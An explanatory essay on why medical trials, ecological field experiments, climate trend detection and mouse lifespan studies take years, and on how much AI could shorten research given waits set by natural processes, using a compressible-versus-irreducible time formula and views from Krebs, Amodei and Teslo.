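# Fixed waiting times in medical, ecological and climate experiments

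## Why some experiments take years

Medical trials, ecological field experiments and climate studies often run for years, and some for decades. Researchers spend part of that time on planning, paperwork, recruitment, laboratory work and writing. They spend the rest waiting to see whether bones break, for one grass to crowd out another, or for the planet to warm by more than its temperature varies from year to year. People disagree about how much of this waiting is avoidable, and the disagreement matters more as artificial intelligence (AI) does more of the thinking in research. Some think natural processes limit how fast the experiments can go. Others expect very capable AI to find ways around most of the wait, and still others think institutions cause much of the delay.

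A trial in Auckland, New Zealand, followed 2,000 women over 65 with moderately low bone density for six years. They received four infusions, 18 months apart, of either zoledronate, a drug that slows the breakdown of bone, or a salt-water placebo. *Decreased nonvertebral fracture incidence with zoledronate use for >3 years* (Reid, Horne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in years one to three, women on the drug broke bones outside the spine at 0.83 times the rate of women on placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. In years four to six, the rate was 0.40 times that of the placebo group.

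At Konza Prairie in Kansas, ecologists have run six experiments in which they give plots of tallgrass prairie the same dose of nitrogen every year. The oldest began in 1986. Komatsu, Avolio and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent timelines, divergent end points*, compared the plants on those plots with the plants on unfertilised ones. In three experiments, the plant communities diverged over about five years. In a fourth, the difference became large only after a decade, and in the remaining two the ecologists sampled too rarely to date the change exactly.

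The climate example concerns a single record. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, estimate that in 2013 or 2014 the world began warming faster than it had in the decades after 1970. Yet when they ran the same test on unadjusted temperatures up to the end of 2024, about ten years after the change, the result still fell short of 95% confidence.

### Where the years go

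Bone responds slowly to zoledronate, some types more slowly than others. The *response lag* is the time between a treatment and the first appearance of its effect. Reid and colleagues point out that the spine consists mostly of spongy bone, which the body renews quickly and which takes up more of the drug, while dense cortical bone elsewhere turns over slowly. Their figures fit this account. The drug cut spinal fractures by about the same proportion in both halves of the trial (rate ratios of 0.41 and 0.38), while most of the benefit elsewhere came late. They formed the hypothesis after the trial ended, so the pattern could still be due to chance, although the difference between the halves was statistically strong (p = 0.004). A larger trial of another bone drug, denosumab, had similar results. *Relationship between bone mineral density changes with denosumab treatment and risk reduction*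 reports that, among the trial's 7,808 women, the drug significantly reduced new spinal fractures at every yearly check, but other fractures only at the 24- and 36-month checks.

The Konza plots also showed a lag. The study there is what ecologists call a *press experiment*, in which the treatment is maintained or repeated throughout. Komatsu and colleagues had expected a wet year, or a boom in grasshoppers or small mammals, to trigger the change in the plants, but they found no such link. They favour the explanation that long-lived grasses suited to poor soil give way slowly, whatever the weather. A lag like this can make the results of a short study misleading. *Autumn nitrogen enrichment destabilizes ecosystem biomass production in a semiarid grassland* describes a six-year experiment in which the number of plant species did not respond to nitrogen for four years and then fell in the last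 two.

Fracture trials also have to wait for fractures. A fracture is a *clinical endpoint*, which *Informed decision-making*, an article on trial statistics, defines as a characteristic that reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers observe a group of people, called a *cohort*, over time, and the evidence grows only as members have such outcomes, which most never do. In the first three years of the Auckland trial, 75 of the 1,000 women on placebo broke a bone outside the spine. They had 84 fractures in total, compared with 70 in the zoledronate group. Counts that small are compatible with a true ratio of zoledronate to placebo fractures anywhere from 0.60 to 1.14, which includes both a large benefit and a slight harm. The trial at that stage had low *statistical power*, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Some trials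 are therefore *event-driven*, meaning that they run until a set number of outcomes has occurred rather than until a set date.

Some outcomes are so uncommon that even a ten-year trial records few of them. *Zoledronate Reduces Vertebral Fracture Risk in Young Postmenopausal Women Without Osteoporosis* (Hannah, Alexander and Trump, 2026) summarises a New Zealand trial that followed 1,054 women aged 50 to 60 for ten years. New spinal fractures appeared in 11.1% of the placebo group and 6.6% of the women who had a single infusion, or roughly 39 women against 23, and the difference was still only borderline significant (p = 0.08). *Anti-fracture Efficacy of 5- or 10- Yearly Zoledronate in Women Aged 50-60y* (Bolland, Nisa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same trial showed no reduction in fractures in the first five years and a reduction of nearly 60% in the next five. This could be because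 the drug acts slowly, or because too few fractures occurred in the first five years for the trial to detect a benefit.

Climate researchers have plenty of data but still have to wait years to detect a trend, because the climate's own fluctuations can hide it. These fluctuations, called *internal variability*, include El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. In *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (2025), trends over five or ten years vary in size and even in sign, and they stabilise only over 15 to 20 years. A deliberate experiment on the climate would face the same problem. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) examines simulations of a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The simulated climates become distinguishable only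 about 8 to 14 years after deployment. Grasslands also have good and bad years. *Prolonged Nutrient Enrichment Slows the Recovery of Biodiversity and Productivity* (He, Barry and colleagues, 2026) analyses 42 years of data from fertiliser plots at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, and averages the plots' trajectories over five-year windows partly for that reason.

Other studies are slow because they must be done in sequence. A company has to learn which dose patients tolerate before it can start a large trial at that dose. Researchers at Cedar Creek had to fertilise plots for years before they could stop and watch the plots recover. In *serial rounds* like these, each experiment depends on the result of the last, so their durations add up.

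Administration adds further delay. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected typical figures in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and a preprint waits on average another 199 days for publication in a journal. One study put peer review at 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours on a round. Some delays are far longer. A group of researchers took 12 years to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept bone density in place of fractures in trials of osteoporosis drugs, according to *Proxy Praxis*, an article from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

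### The arithmetic of a fixed wait

Hebenstreit and colleagues wanted to estimate how much general-purpose AI could speed up biomedical research, and for this they split a project's duration in two. *Compressible time* goes on thinking, handling, paperwork or recruitment, and better tools or more staff can shorten it. The *irreducible wait*, which they call non-compressible time, is the part that the thing studied sets. Their formula is:

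Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of compressible laboratory work and 3 months of biological waiting. Suppose AI makes the cognitive work 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster. Those factors come from the upper range of published speed-ups, and most of the eight biomedical researchers whom the team surveyed thought them too high for designing and running experiments. The sum is then:

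24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project runs ten times faster. The wait took up about 8% of the original 36 months, and it now takes up 3 months of 3.6, or 83%. Faster AI has almost nothing left to work on. Even with infinite acceleration factors the project would last three months, so the speed-up can never exceed 36 ÷ 3, or twelve times. In general:

Greatest possible speed-up = total time ÷ irreducible wait

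If the wait is 24 months and the total is still 36, 12 months of work can be compressed. In the original example, 33 compressible months shrank to 0.6, an overall factor of 55. The same factor shortens 12 months to about 0.2, so the project takes 24.2 months.

| Irreducible wait within a 36-month project | Duration after acceleration | Speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.6 months | 10 times | 12 times |
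| 12 months | 12.4 months | 2.9 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 24.2 months | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

If anything, the formula overstates how much time AI could save, because it adds the parts together as though nobody did other work during the wait. A team that drafts its paper while waiting for the grass to grow already has a shorter project, so a faster assistant would save it less time.

Serial rounds multiply the whole expression. If a chain has k rounds, and each contains compressible time C and an irreducible wait N, then with an acceleration factor a:

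Total time = k × (C ÷ a + N)

A chain of k rounds, each with a fixed wait of N, takes at least k × N, however much the other work is accelerated. Three rounds of the project with a 24-month wait take nine years without acceleration and about six with it. Good judgement can still reduce k, since a team that picks the right experiment first may need one round instead of three.

Running projects side by side increases *throughput*, the number of results per unit of time, but does not shorten the *elapsed time* from the start of a project to its answer. If a hundred teams each start the 24.2-month project on the same day, they finish a hundred projects in about two years, or some fifty a year. Each team still takes 24.2 months, so a follow-up that needs one team's answer cannot begin any sooner than if that team had worked alone.

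Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that published speed-ups often mix the number of experiments completed per day with the wait for each result. They cite an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in 8 days. Each would have taken about half a day by hand, so they count this as a speed-up of about 40 times. But the system handled 16 samples at once. If it worked in full batches around the clock, each batch took about four and a half hours, so the speed-up for a chemist waiting for a single result would have been much smaller.

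Parallel work can shorten a chain of experiments only if later rounds start before the earlier results are in. Researchers would then have to run every follow-up that might matter. With ten possible follow-ups to each result, a chain of three rounds grows from 3 experiments to 111. That may be affordable with dishes of cells, but it is not with trials of 2,000 women.

### What "fixed" means

The formula takes the irreducible wait as a given number, but people use the word "fixed" loosely. One researcher in the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues said that taking blood from 200 people takes a definite time, but more nurses would shorten it, so that time is compressible. Another pointed to the "fundamental time-frame of the experiment", which in that case meant looking at an effect three months after an intervention. This wait depends on the research question, and a researcher who only needed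 the effect after one month would have an answer sooner.

The wait often depends on what researchers choose to measure. A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier measurement, such as tumour size or bone density, that researchers use in place of a clinical endpoint. They expect it to predict the benefit to the patient, although, as the FDA explains, it does not measure that benefit. In December 2025 the FDA accepted the change in hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. Fracture trials take two to five years, so using this surrogate shortens follow-up by at most three years, and sometimes not at all.

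The date at which accelerated warming becomes visible also depends on what is measured. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun and subtracted them from the temperature record. The acceleration then passed 98% confidence in all five of their data sets without extra years of waiting, though they concede that the subtraction is imperfect and may leave some of El Niño's effect in 2023 and 2024. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, asked when a cautious analyst could first have detected the acceleration. Even after accounting for El Niño and the sun, the analyst could have detected it in mid-2023 in one data set, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third, but not by the end of 2025 in the remaining two. The choice to average over the whole globe also matters. *Spatial emergence of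 acceleration in global warming* (2026) reports that strong evidence appears first in certain high-latitude regions, which a global mean combines with places where the signal is still weak.

A wait is harder to shorten when the research question determines its length, because a shorter study would answer a different question. Most osteoporosis trials last no more than three years because, according to Reid and colleagues, that is the shortest time in which a trial can show that a drug prevents fractures, which regulators require before they register it. A three-year trial does not show what the drug does in year six. At Cedar Creek, researchers stopped fertilising some plots after 10 years and parts of others after 32. Studying how grassland recovers from 32 years of fertiliser requires waiting 32 years before the recovery begins, compared with 10 years for the plots where fertilising stopped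 earlier.

Researchers can find a way to shorten any wait except one set by physical, chemical or biological processes. On the Cedar Creek plots that had received a decade of heavy fertiliser, the number of plant species did not start to recover until the third decade after the fertiliser stopped, and in the fourth it was still below that of untreated ground. Researchers suggest that seeds of the lost species are slow to arrive and that the soil itself has changed. They could look for a field where fertilising stopped decades ago, so that the waiting has already happened. They could also sow the missing species, which might well speed up the recovery, but then they would no longer be observing how a grassland recovers without help.

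## The view that nature sets the pace

The ecologist Charles Krebs, of the University of British Columbia, thinks his field cannot avoid waits like the one at Cedar Creek. In a blog essay, *The Problem of Time in Ecology*, he argues that researchers should start with a hypothesis and then work out how many repeats of the relevant period they need to test it. If that period is a year, two or three years of data support only very tentative conclusions. Funders usually pay for three to five years, about the time it takes to get a degree, but forests often take 100 to 500 years to grow back.

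Timber companies cut down old forest assuming that replanted seedlings will restore it. Krebs mentions a study of burnt land in British Columbia in which replanting did not increase the carbon stored over 55 years of recovery. The researchers could not have shortened those 55 years by organising their work differently. Longer grants would allow studies that better match the forest's pace, but the trees would grow no faster. Long projects are also hard to keep going once the scientists who designed them retire, so someone would have to take them over.

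Krebs adds that the forest changes while ecologists study it. Almost all field work assumes a stable environment, but as the climate changes, results from one decade may not apply well to the next. *The Time Frame of Ecological Science* compares applying them anyway to extending a fitted line beyond the range of the data. Researchers could instead create the future conditions now, for instance by warming corals by 5°C to see how many survive. Krebs regards this as the classic experimental method, but it works only if researchers know which variables to change, and he thinks ecologists do not yet know. He sees "no way out of this empirical box" and thinks it sets ecology and medicine apart from physics and chemistry.

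Climate change is a problem for long studies as well as short ones. A fifty-year study records how a forest grew under conditions that may no longer exist when the study ends. Krebs accepts this and asks whether ecologists should monitor many places, as meteorologists do with weather stations, instead of studying a few sites closely. His case for a fixed wait therefore rests mainly on how slowly trees and other organisms grow.

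### How much room the wait leaves for AI

Krebs says medicine is in the same position as ecology. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 publications to estimate how much AI could speed up biomedical research. Most were either below 3 or much higher, above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. The factors of 25 and 100 in their worked example come from the higher group.

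Some of the 20 factors are weak evidence. Three come from one protein-engineering project, whose researchers achieved at most a twofold speed-up. They thought better planning could have made the work three to six times faster, and continuous operation 15 to 50 times faster. Another factor comes from a PhD student who reported repeating years of work in a week on a robotic platform. Most of the evidence concerns test-tube experiments and computation, so it shows little about whole animals or patients, which is why Hebenstreit and colleagues added the irreducible wait to their formula.

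The eight senior researchers in their survey each judged the factors against a project they had led or coordinated. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought the factor was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about running experiments, and seven about generating hypotheses. They disagreed about how important biological and physical time limits are. Three called them crucial, one major, two moderate, one minor and one insignificant.

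Eight respondents are too few to show how common an opinion is, though they can show that it exists and is probably not rare. Even if the team had picked the eight at random, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. For the four who rated biological time a major or crucial limit, the range is 16% to 84%. The team instead approached researchers who had published in prominent journals such as *Immunity* and *Nature*, and asked them about a technology that does not exist yet. One respondent expected "to be wrong about most of" the estimates.

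Their accounts of how long their own projects took are probably more reliable. The projects took 72 months on average, including about 20 months of running experiments. Even if none of those 20 months could have been cut, shortening the other 52 could in principle have made the projects up to 3.6 times faster. Biology would limit the pace of work like theirs only after AI had sped up nearly everything else.

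How much AI can speed up research varies by field. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, and that AI could plausibly speed the field up tenfold. Tenfold is also the most AI could achieve if the other 10% stays fixed. Physicists who want to know what dark matter is have less to gain, because they need observations from a physical detector. An article in Scientific American uses this example to argue that science depends on the real world in a way that "cannot be overcome by computation alone".

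The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the promised acceleration for a different reason, which concerns institutions and would apply even in fields without slow natural processes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as transformative but still "normal". In *Could AI slow science?* (2025) they question the common-sense view that science will speed up greatly as AI takes on every step from reading the literature to peer review. They note that many early predictions about a technology's effect on an institution were badly wrong. The Catholic Church, for example, welcomed the printing press as a way to strengthen its authority by printing Bibles.

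### Waiting for mice to die

In research on ageing, most of a project is spent waiting. In 2003 the US National Institute on Aging set up the Interventions Testing Program (ITP) to find out which compounds lengthen the lives of mice. The Jackson Laboratory's *What makes us live longer… and how do we know?* (2026) describes the procedure. Scientists propose compounds, and a committee picks the strongest proposals. After short pilot studies, the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio all run the same experiment at the same time. This saves the years it would take to repeat the experiment afterwards.

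Under the protocol in the Mouse Phenome Database, staff give each compound to 44 males and 36 females at each of three sites, 240 mice in all. Another 480 mice serve as untreated controls. The mice are full siblings from a cross of four strains, but each is genetically unique, so a result is less likely to reflect the typical disease of a single strain. Treatment usually starts at four months of age. Staff then check the cages every day until each mouse dies or is so ill that it is unlikely to live another two days.

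Strong, Nelson and colleagues (2025) reported on the 2021 cohort in *Extension of lifespan by epicatechin, halofuginone and mitoglitazone*. Half of the untreated males had died by 794 days and half of the untreated females by 870. By about 1,070 days, or nearly three years, 90% of the males had died, and the females reached that point ten days later. The paper came out in September 2025. If the whole project took four years and three of them were spent waiting for deaths, doing everything else instantly would have made it only a third faster.

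The programme's best-known result concerns rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take to suppress the immune system. In *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice*, Harrison, Strong and colleagues (2009) gave it to mice from the age of 600 days, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. Life expectancy from that age rose by 28% in males and 38% in females, and the age by which 90% had died rose by 9% in males and 14% in females. At two sites, treated and control mice had eaten slightly different food before day 600, which may explain part of the benefit in males there. But both sexes also lived longer at the Jackson Laboratory, where the food was the same. *Bench to bedside*, a 2026 review, calls rapamycin the most reproducible compound of its kind, after studies by at least twelve other groups.

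Starting treatment late can also shorten the wait. A laboratory that kept a stock of 600-day-old mice could run the same test in under two years, though someone would first have to keep the mice to that age. Such a test would not show what a drug does when treatment begins in youth.

### Animals that die sooner

Researchers can also switch to an animal with a shorter life. The African turquoise killifish comes from ponds that last only about four months a year, according to *Molecular evolution of animal aging* (2026), and it grows, breeds and ages fast. *Multi-tissue transcriptomic aging atlas reveals predictive aging biomarkers in the killifish* (Costa, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts its median lifespan at four to six months, about a fifth of a mouse's. A team could therefore run about five killifish experiments one after another in the time one mouse experiment takes. In an interview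 with the Lifespan Research Institute, a researcher said that worms and fruit flies also let students and junior scientists get data in a year instead of three or four.

Studies of yeast, worms and flies helped researchers choose rapamycin as a good candidate to test in mice, but the mouse test still took three years. In 2003 biologists found that worms with a mutation in TOR, the gene for the protein that rapamycin inhibits, lived longer. Other groups found the same in yeast and flies, and then showed that rapamycin itself lengthened the life of yeast. *Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases* recounts how these results led a scientist in Texas to propose the mouse test, which began in 2006 and gave its result in 2009.

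Many results in short-lived animals do not carry over to longer-lived ones. The researcher in the interview estimated that a "small, but not zero proportion" of discoveries about ageing in invertebrates also apply to mammals. Dichloroacetate, for instance, lengthened life in fruit flies and worms, but had no significant effect on mice of either sex when the ITP later tested it in the 2021 cohort.

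Killifish are closer relatives of mammals, with vertebrate organs and tissues, but their short life may make them a poor model. They live longer when researchers remove the cells that produce eggs and sperm. *Emerging insights in senescence* notes that this resembles what happens in worms, and suggests a life cycle built around a single burst of reproduction. A drug that slows ageing of that kind might do little for a mouse or a person. Lifespan Research Institute's *Why Long-Lived Animals Are Needed for Life Extension Studies* describes a preprint in which a team including Matt Kaeberlein and Brian Kennedy argues for testing on longer-lived animals, which would lengthen the wait.

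### Effects that have not yet begun

Three of the six compounds in the 2021 cohort lengthened life, but only in male mice. Epicatechin, a substance found in cocoa, raised median lifespan by about 5%, and halofuginone, which limits inflammation, raised it by about 9%. Strong and colleagues found that neither compound affected survival until after midlife, so an experiment stopped at midlife would have missed both benefits. Mitoglitazone, an experimental diabetes drug, also raised the median by about 9%, but its benefit faded with age, and the difference from the controls was no longer significant by the time 90% of the mice had died.

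The strongest argument for a fixed wait generalises from cases like these. Suppose that a drug either does nothing or starts to prevent deaths at some age T. Before T, both hypotheses predict the same deaths with the same probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a researcher should assign to a late effect after seeing the data:

Odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if there is a late effect ÷ probability of the data if there is no effect)

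Until T, the fraction equals exactly 1, so the odds do not change. More mice, a better statistical method or a more intelligent analyst cannot reveal the effect from early data alone, because it has not yet begun and the data contain no difference to find.

The words "by themselves" matter because other knowledge can change the odds before the experiment starts. Researchers may know how a drug works, or what it did in another species. They may also track something that changes before the number of deaths does, such as a biological measure of ageing. But then they have to know that a change in this measure leads to fewer deaths, and at some point someone has to wait for deaths to learn this.

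The argument also does not apply to an effect that has begun but is still too small to see, which a larger experiment could detect. In practice, such an effect is hard to distinguish from one that has not begun. Few mice die in the first half of life, so a survival curve could hardly show a benefit then, even if the drug were already working. Strong and colleagues also suggest that epicatechin and halofuginone may reach effective levels in the blood only in older animals. If so, a higher dose might work in younger mice, and the delay would be partly a result of the dose.

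Rapamycin's effect appeared earlier. Harrison and colleagues also gave the drug to a separate group of mice starting at 270 days old, and analysed the deaths when 51% of the females and 68% of the males had died. Treated mice of both sexes were already dying at a significantly lower rate. The team could conclude that the drug worked without waiting for the remaining mice to die, but could not yet tell how much it lengthened life or whether it raised the maximum lifespan. So not every lifespan experiment has to run to the end. But researchers testing a new compound do not know in advance whether its effect will appear early, as rapamycin's did, or late, as halofuginone's did.

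### How many experiments a question needs

All of this limits how fast a single experiment can go. It has much less bearing on how many experiments researchers need, and critics of the view that nature sets the pace can reply that AI would save time by reducing that number. Hebenstreit and colleagues left out the possibility that AI might pick the experiments most worth running or replace some with simulations, and they acknowledge that either could reduce the remaining wait. One researcher in their survey described a project that spent 12 months of experiments optimising the wrong thing. Better advice at the start could have saved that year without speeding up cell growth. The same researcher was not sure that human-level AI would have given that advice, and worried that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than people do.

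Krebs also thinks that poor reasoning wastes years. He recommends that every ecologist read John Platt's 1964 paper on "strong inference", a method in which scientists list rival hypotheses, run the experiment that would rule out as many as possible, and repeat. He thinks much ecological work comes to nothing because researchers fail to specify the alternatives, change their questions or give up on hard topics.

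Choosing better compounds and doses could save mice, money and time in lifespan research. Of the first 60 compounds that the ITP tested, 14 lengthened life in at least one sex. The programme tests several compounds side by side, so leaving out the failures would save mice and money more than years. Repeat tests add more time, because each new cohort takes up to another three years to die. Researchers have tested six of the successful compounds again in later cohorts, at other doses or for other periods. In the 2021 cohort, forskolin raised the median lifespan of males by about 8% without reaching statistical significance, and Strong and colleagues think that a different dose might do better. If it takes three cohorts to find the right dose, the search lasts about nine years, and an AI that picked the right dose at the start would cut that to three.

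The AI could not cut the last three years in the same way, because someone would still have to test the dose. To choose a good dose, it would also need to know how doses affect lifespan, and much of that knowledge comes from earlier lifespan experiments. There are many of these for rapamycin, but few or none for a new kind of drug. Foresters who want to know which trees will thrive in the climate of 2100 have even less evidence, because no forest has yet grown in that climate.

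## The view that powerful AI can work around the wait

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology, expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He expects this even though he accepts that "cells and animals run at a fixed speed", that many experiments must be done in sequence, and that a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum length that extra intelligence cannot reduce.

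The 5 to 10 years start when someone builds what Amodei calls powerful AI. He means a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can order materials and direct laboratory robots or human staff. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of a tool for analysis, whereas he means a virtual biologist that designs and directs experiments and invents new ways to measure the results.

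### A faster supply of discoveries

Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries account for more than half of its progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. A small number of people make most of them, and often the same person makes several, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than random search. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the immune system of bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, many copies of an AI could work on them at once.

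The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The same people may keep making discoveries because an early success brings them money, equipment and good students. Experiments that had to come first may have taken up part of the 25 years before gene editing. It is also easy to see in hindsight which oddity of bacteria deserved attention, and nobody keeps a list of others that looked just as promising and led nowhere. Amodei calls his figures guesses.

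The rate of discovery could rise tenfold without each project running ten times faster, because laboratories could also run more projects at once. For the projects in the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues, the speedup from AI is capped at 3.6 times. If AI made projects that much faster and laboratories ran three times as many at once, they would produce about eleven times as many results a year. Amodei's forecast is largely about the total rate of discovery, so it is compatible with a fixed wait in every project.

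But running more projects takes more laboratories. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a new hypothesis to fall towards zero while the cost of testing it stays high. They warn that without large investments in equipment, automated ideas will only "shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

### Why a century does not fit into one year

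Amodei is open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he admits may sound absurd, but he is "very skeptical" that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one. Spread over ten years, the first would be the same hundredfold speed-up as the second, but it would leave time for many more rounds of experiments and instrument-building, done one after another. Each round takes a certain time to give a result, and researchers need a certain number of rounds to learn what they cannot work out by logic. If a round takes a year, a ten-year programme has room for ten, whereas in a one-year programme every animal experiment and every new microscope would have to work first time.

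The forecast therefore depends on how long a round takes, and in medicine the slowest rounds are often clinical trials. Amodei allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well, and assumes that developers will need "a few tries". Three tries at that pace fit into 5 to 10 years, but they would take 12 if each lasted four years. Even he expects a longer wait for drugs against ageing. He lists a doubling of the human lifespan among the likely achievements, but concedes in a footnote that nobody may know by the end of the period whether it has happened. He hopes that reliable markers of ageing will give earlier answers.

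### From better drugs to faster trials

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell its benefit from chance. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial, and regulators act on it faster, as when they approved the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. He also hopes that AI will produce better cell and animal models, or even simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in people and developers need fewer tries.

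The one-year figure came up again in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work, and Amodei answered that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then said, "suppose it takes a year for the clinical trials". People have since attributed that estimate to Amodei. It is close to the figure in his essay, but he did not give it in the interview. Later in the conversation, Amodei worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle them, and he called for reform.

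Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, was among those who attributed the estimate to him, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Teslo objects that a trial's chance of success is separate from its speed. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may well raise that share. But even when a drug is almost certain to work, researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the outcome, and these steps take just as long.

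Osteoporosis is a good test of her point because researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will work. Rats with their ovaries removed lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and a drug that helps the rats usually helps women too. According to Teslo, 83.7% of osteoporosis trials succeed in Phase III, the large final stage before approval, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Even so, these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, and they depend on falls and general health as well as on bone, so a better rat model would not make them happen sooner.

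A higher success rate does save time in another way, because developers need fewer trials. Suppose a company tests one drug after another in four-year trials, each with the same chance of success, until one works. On average:

Time to the first success = length of one trial ÷ chance of success

With the typical Phase III success rate of 57.8%, this comes to 6.9 years. With the 83.7% rate in osteoporosis it comes to 4.8 years, and if success were certain it would be 4 years. So Amodei is right that better models would save time by reducing the number of tries. In osteoporosis, however, rats have already provided most of that saving, and perfect prediction would save only about nine months more. Better models would save more time for diseases that have poor animal models.

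Teslo doubts that AI will predict so well unless it has more trials to learn from. Most AI systems for drug development learn from test-tube and animal experiments, whose results often do not hold in people. Better predictions require data from patients, which come mainly from small early trials. Those trials are short enough to repeat several times within Amodei's 5 to 10 years, so the need for them is a less serious obstacle for him than the length of the final trials.

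Long trials also affect which drugs companies test. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, which Teslo blames mainly on the cost of proving that such drugs prevent fractures. She cites an estimate that each year cut from the time to market raises research and development spending by 7% to 23%. The FDA's acceptance of bone density as a surrogate endpoint may therefore bring some companies back to osteoporosis research.

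### What a large effect can save

Teslo's example counts against the idea that reliable drugs have quick trials, but less against Amodei's essay, whose argument depends on the size of a drug's effect. An osteoporosis drug can be almost certain to prevent some fractures but prevent too few for a short trial to detect the effect.

The Auckland trial shows roughly how much time a large effect could save. In its first three years, roughly one woman a fortnight in the placebo group broke a bone outside the spine. If a drug had prevented all such fractures from the first day, the researchers could have detected the effect within about six months, when about a dozen women on placebo and none on the drug would have had one. Zoledronate's large effect came only in the second half of the trial, so researchers would have had to wait for it even if they had known how strong it would become. A drug that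 acts only on bone is also unlikely to prevent all fractures, because so many follow falls.

Psoriasis, a skin disease, is closer to what Amodei has in mind. The drug company Takeda (2025) reported on two Phase III trials of zasocitinib, a daily pill, with 693 and 1,108 participants. After 16 weeks, more than half of those on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, including about 30% whose skin was completely clear. On one measure, the drug was already significantly better than placebo after four weeks. All the participants had psoriasis at the start, so each could provide evidence about whether the drug worked, unlike the many women in a fracture trial who never break a bone.

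Even these trials took much longer than 16 weeks. Takeda planned one to last 52 weeks and the other 60, including a period in which some patients stopped the drug and then restarted it. An early difference in patients' skin could not show how long the benefit would last or whether side effects would appear after months of treatment. In 2022, Fierce Biotech's *Nimbus on cloud 9* reported that Phase III would start the following year. If it did, the first results came between two and three years later. Much of that time was presumably spent finding 1,801 patients in 21 countries and collecting and analysing their data, which a better drug does little to speed up.

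Researchers can stop a trial early if an interim analysis shows an overwhelming benefit, as Teslo acknowledges. This helps most when the outcome that matters comes soon. For a drug that people will take for decades, stopping early also leaves less time to notice harm.

Large effects may become harder to find as medicine improves. Tomašev and colleagues point out that each new drug has to be judged against a growing number of existing ones. Once one pill clears most people's skin, a second has little room to improve on it. They also warn that personalised treatments could divide patients into ever smaller groups, which would make it slower to recruit enough of them. But a treatment that suits its patients better may have a larger effect, and its trial would then need fewer people.

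A reader commenting at Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, objects that the slowness of today's trials is not very relevant to a world in which a century of progress takes 5 to 10 years. The objection is fair where the delay comes from paperwork or recruitment. Amodei, too, expects some limits to hold only at first, because AI could develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. But researchers would first have to check such a method against real outcomes, as they would a marker of ageing, and for a new kind of drug that means waiting for those outcomes.

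### How AI-designed drugs have fared

Santoro (2026), writing for ProMarket, cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached human trials. In Phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small group, 80% to 90% succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, about 40% succeeded, the same as for other drugs. The percentages are rough because there were so few molecules, but they suggest that AI has become good at designing safe molecules and is no better than people at predicting what will cure a disease. These results cannot settle whether Amodei is right, because the AI he describes is much more powerful than the tools companies have used so far.

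The consultants estimate that an AI-designed drug has a 9% to 18% chance of reaching the market, about twice the usual 5% to 10%. They had to assume ordinary success rates in Phase III because there was no Phase III record for such drugs. All of the estimated gain comes from the early stage, where a trial costs about $4 million on average, while a Phase III trial costs $20 million or more.

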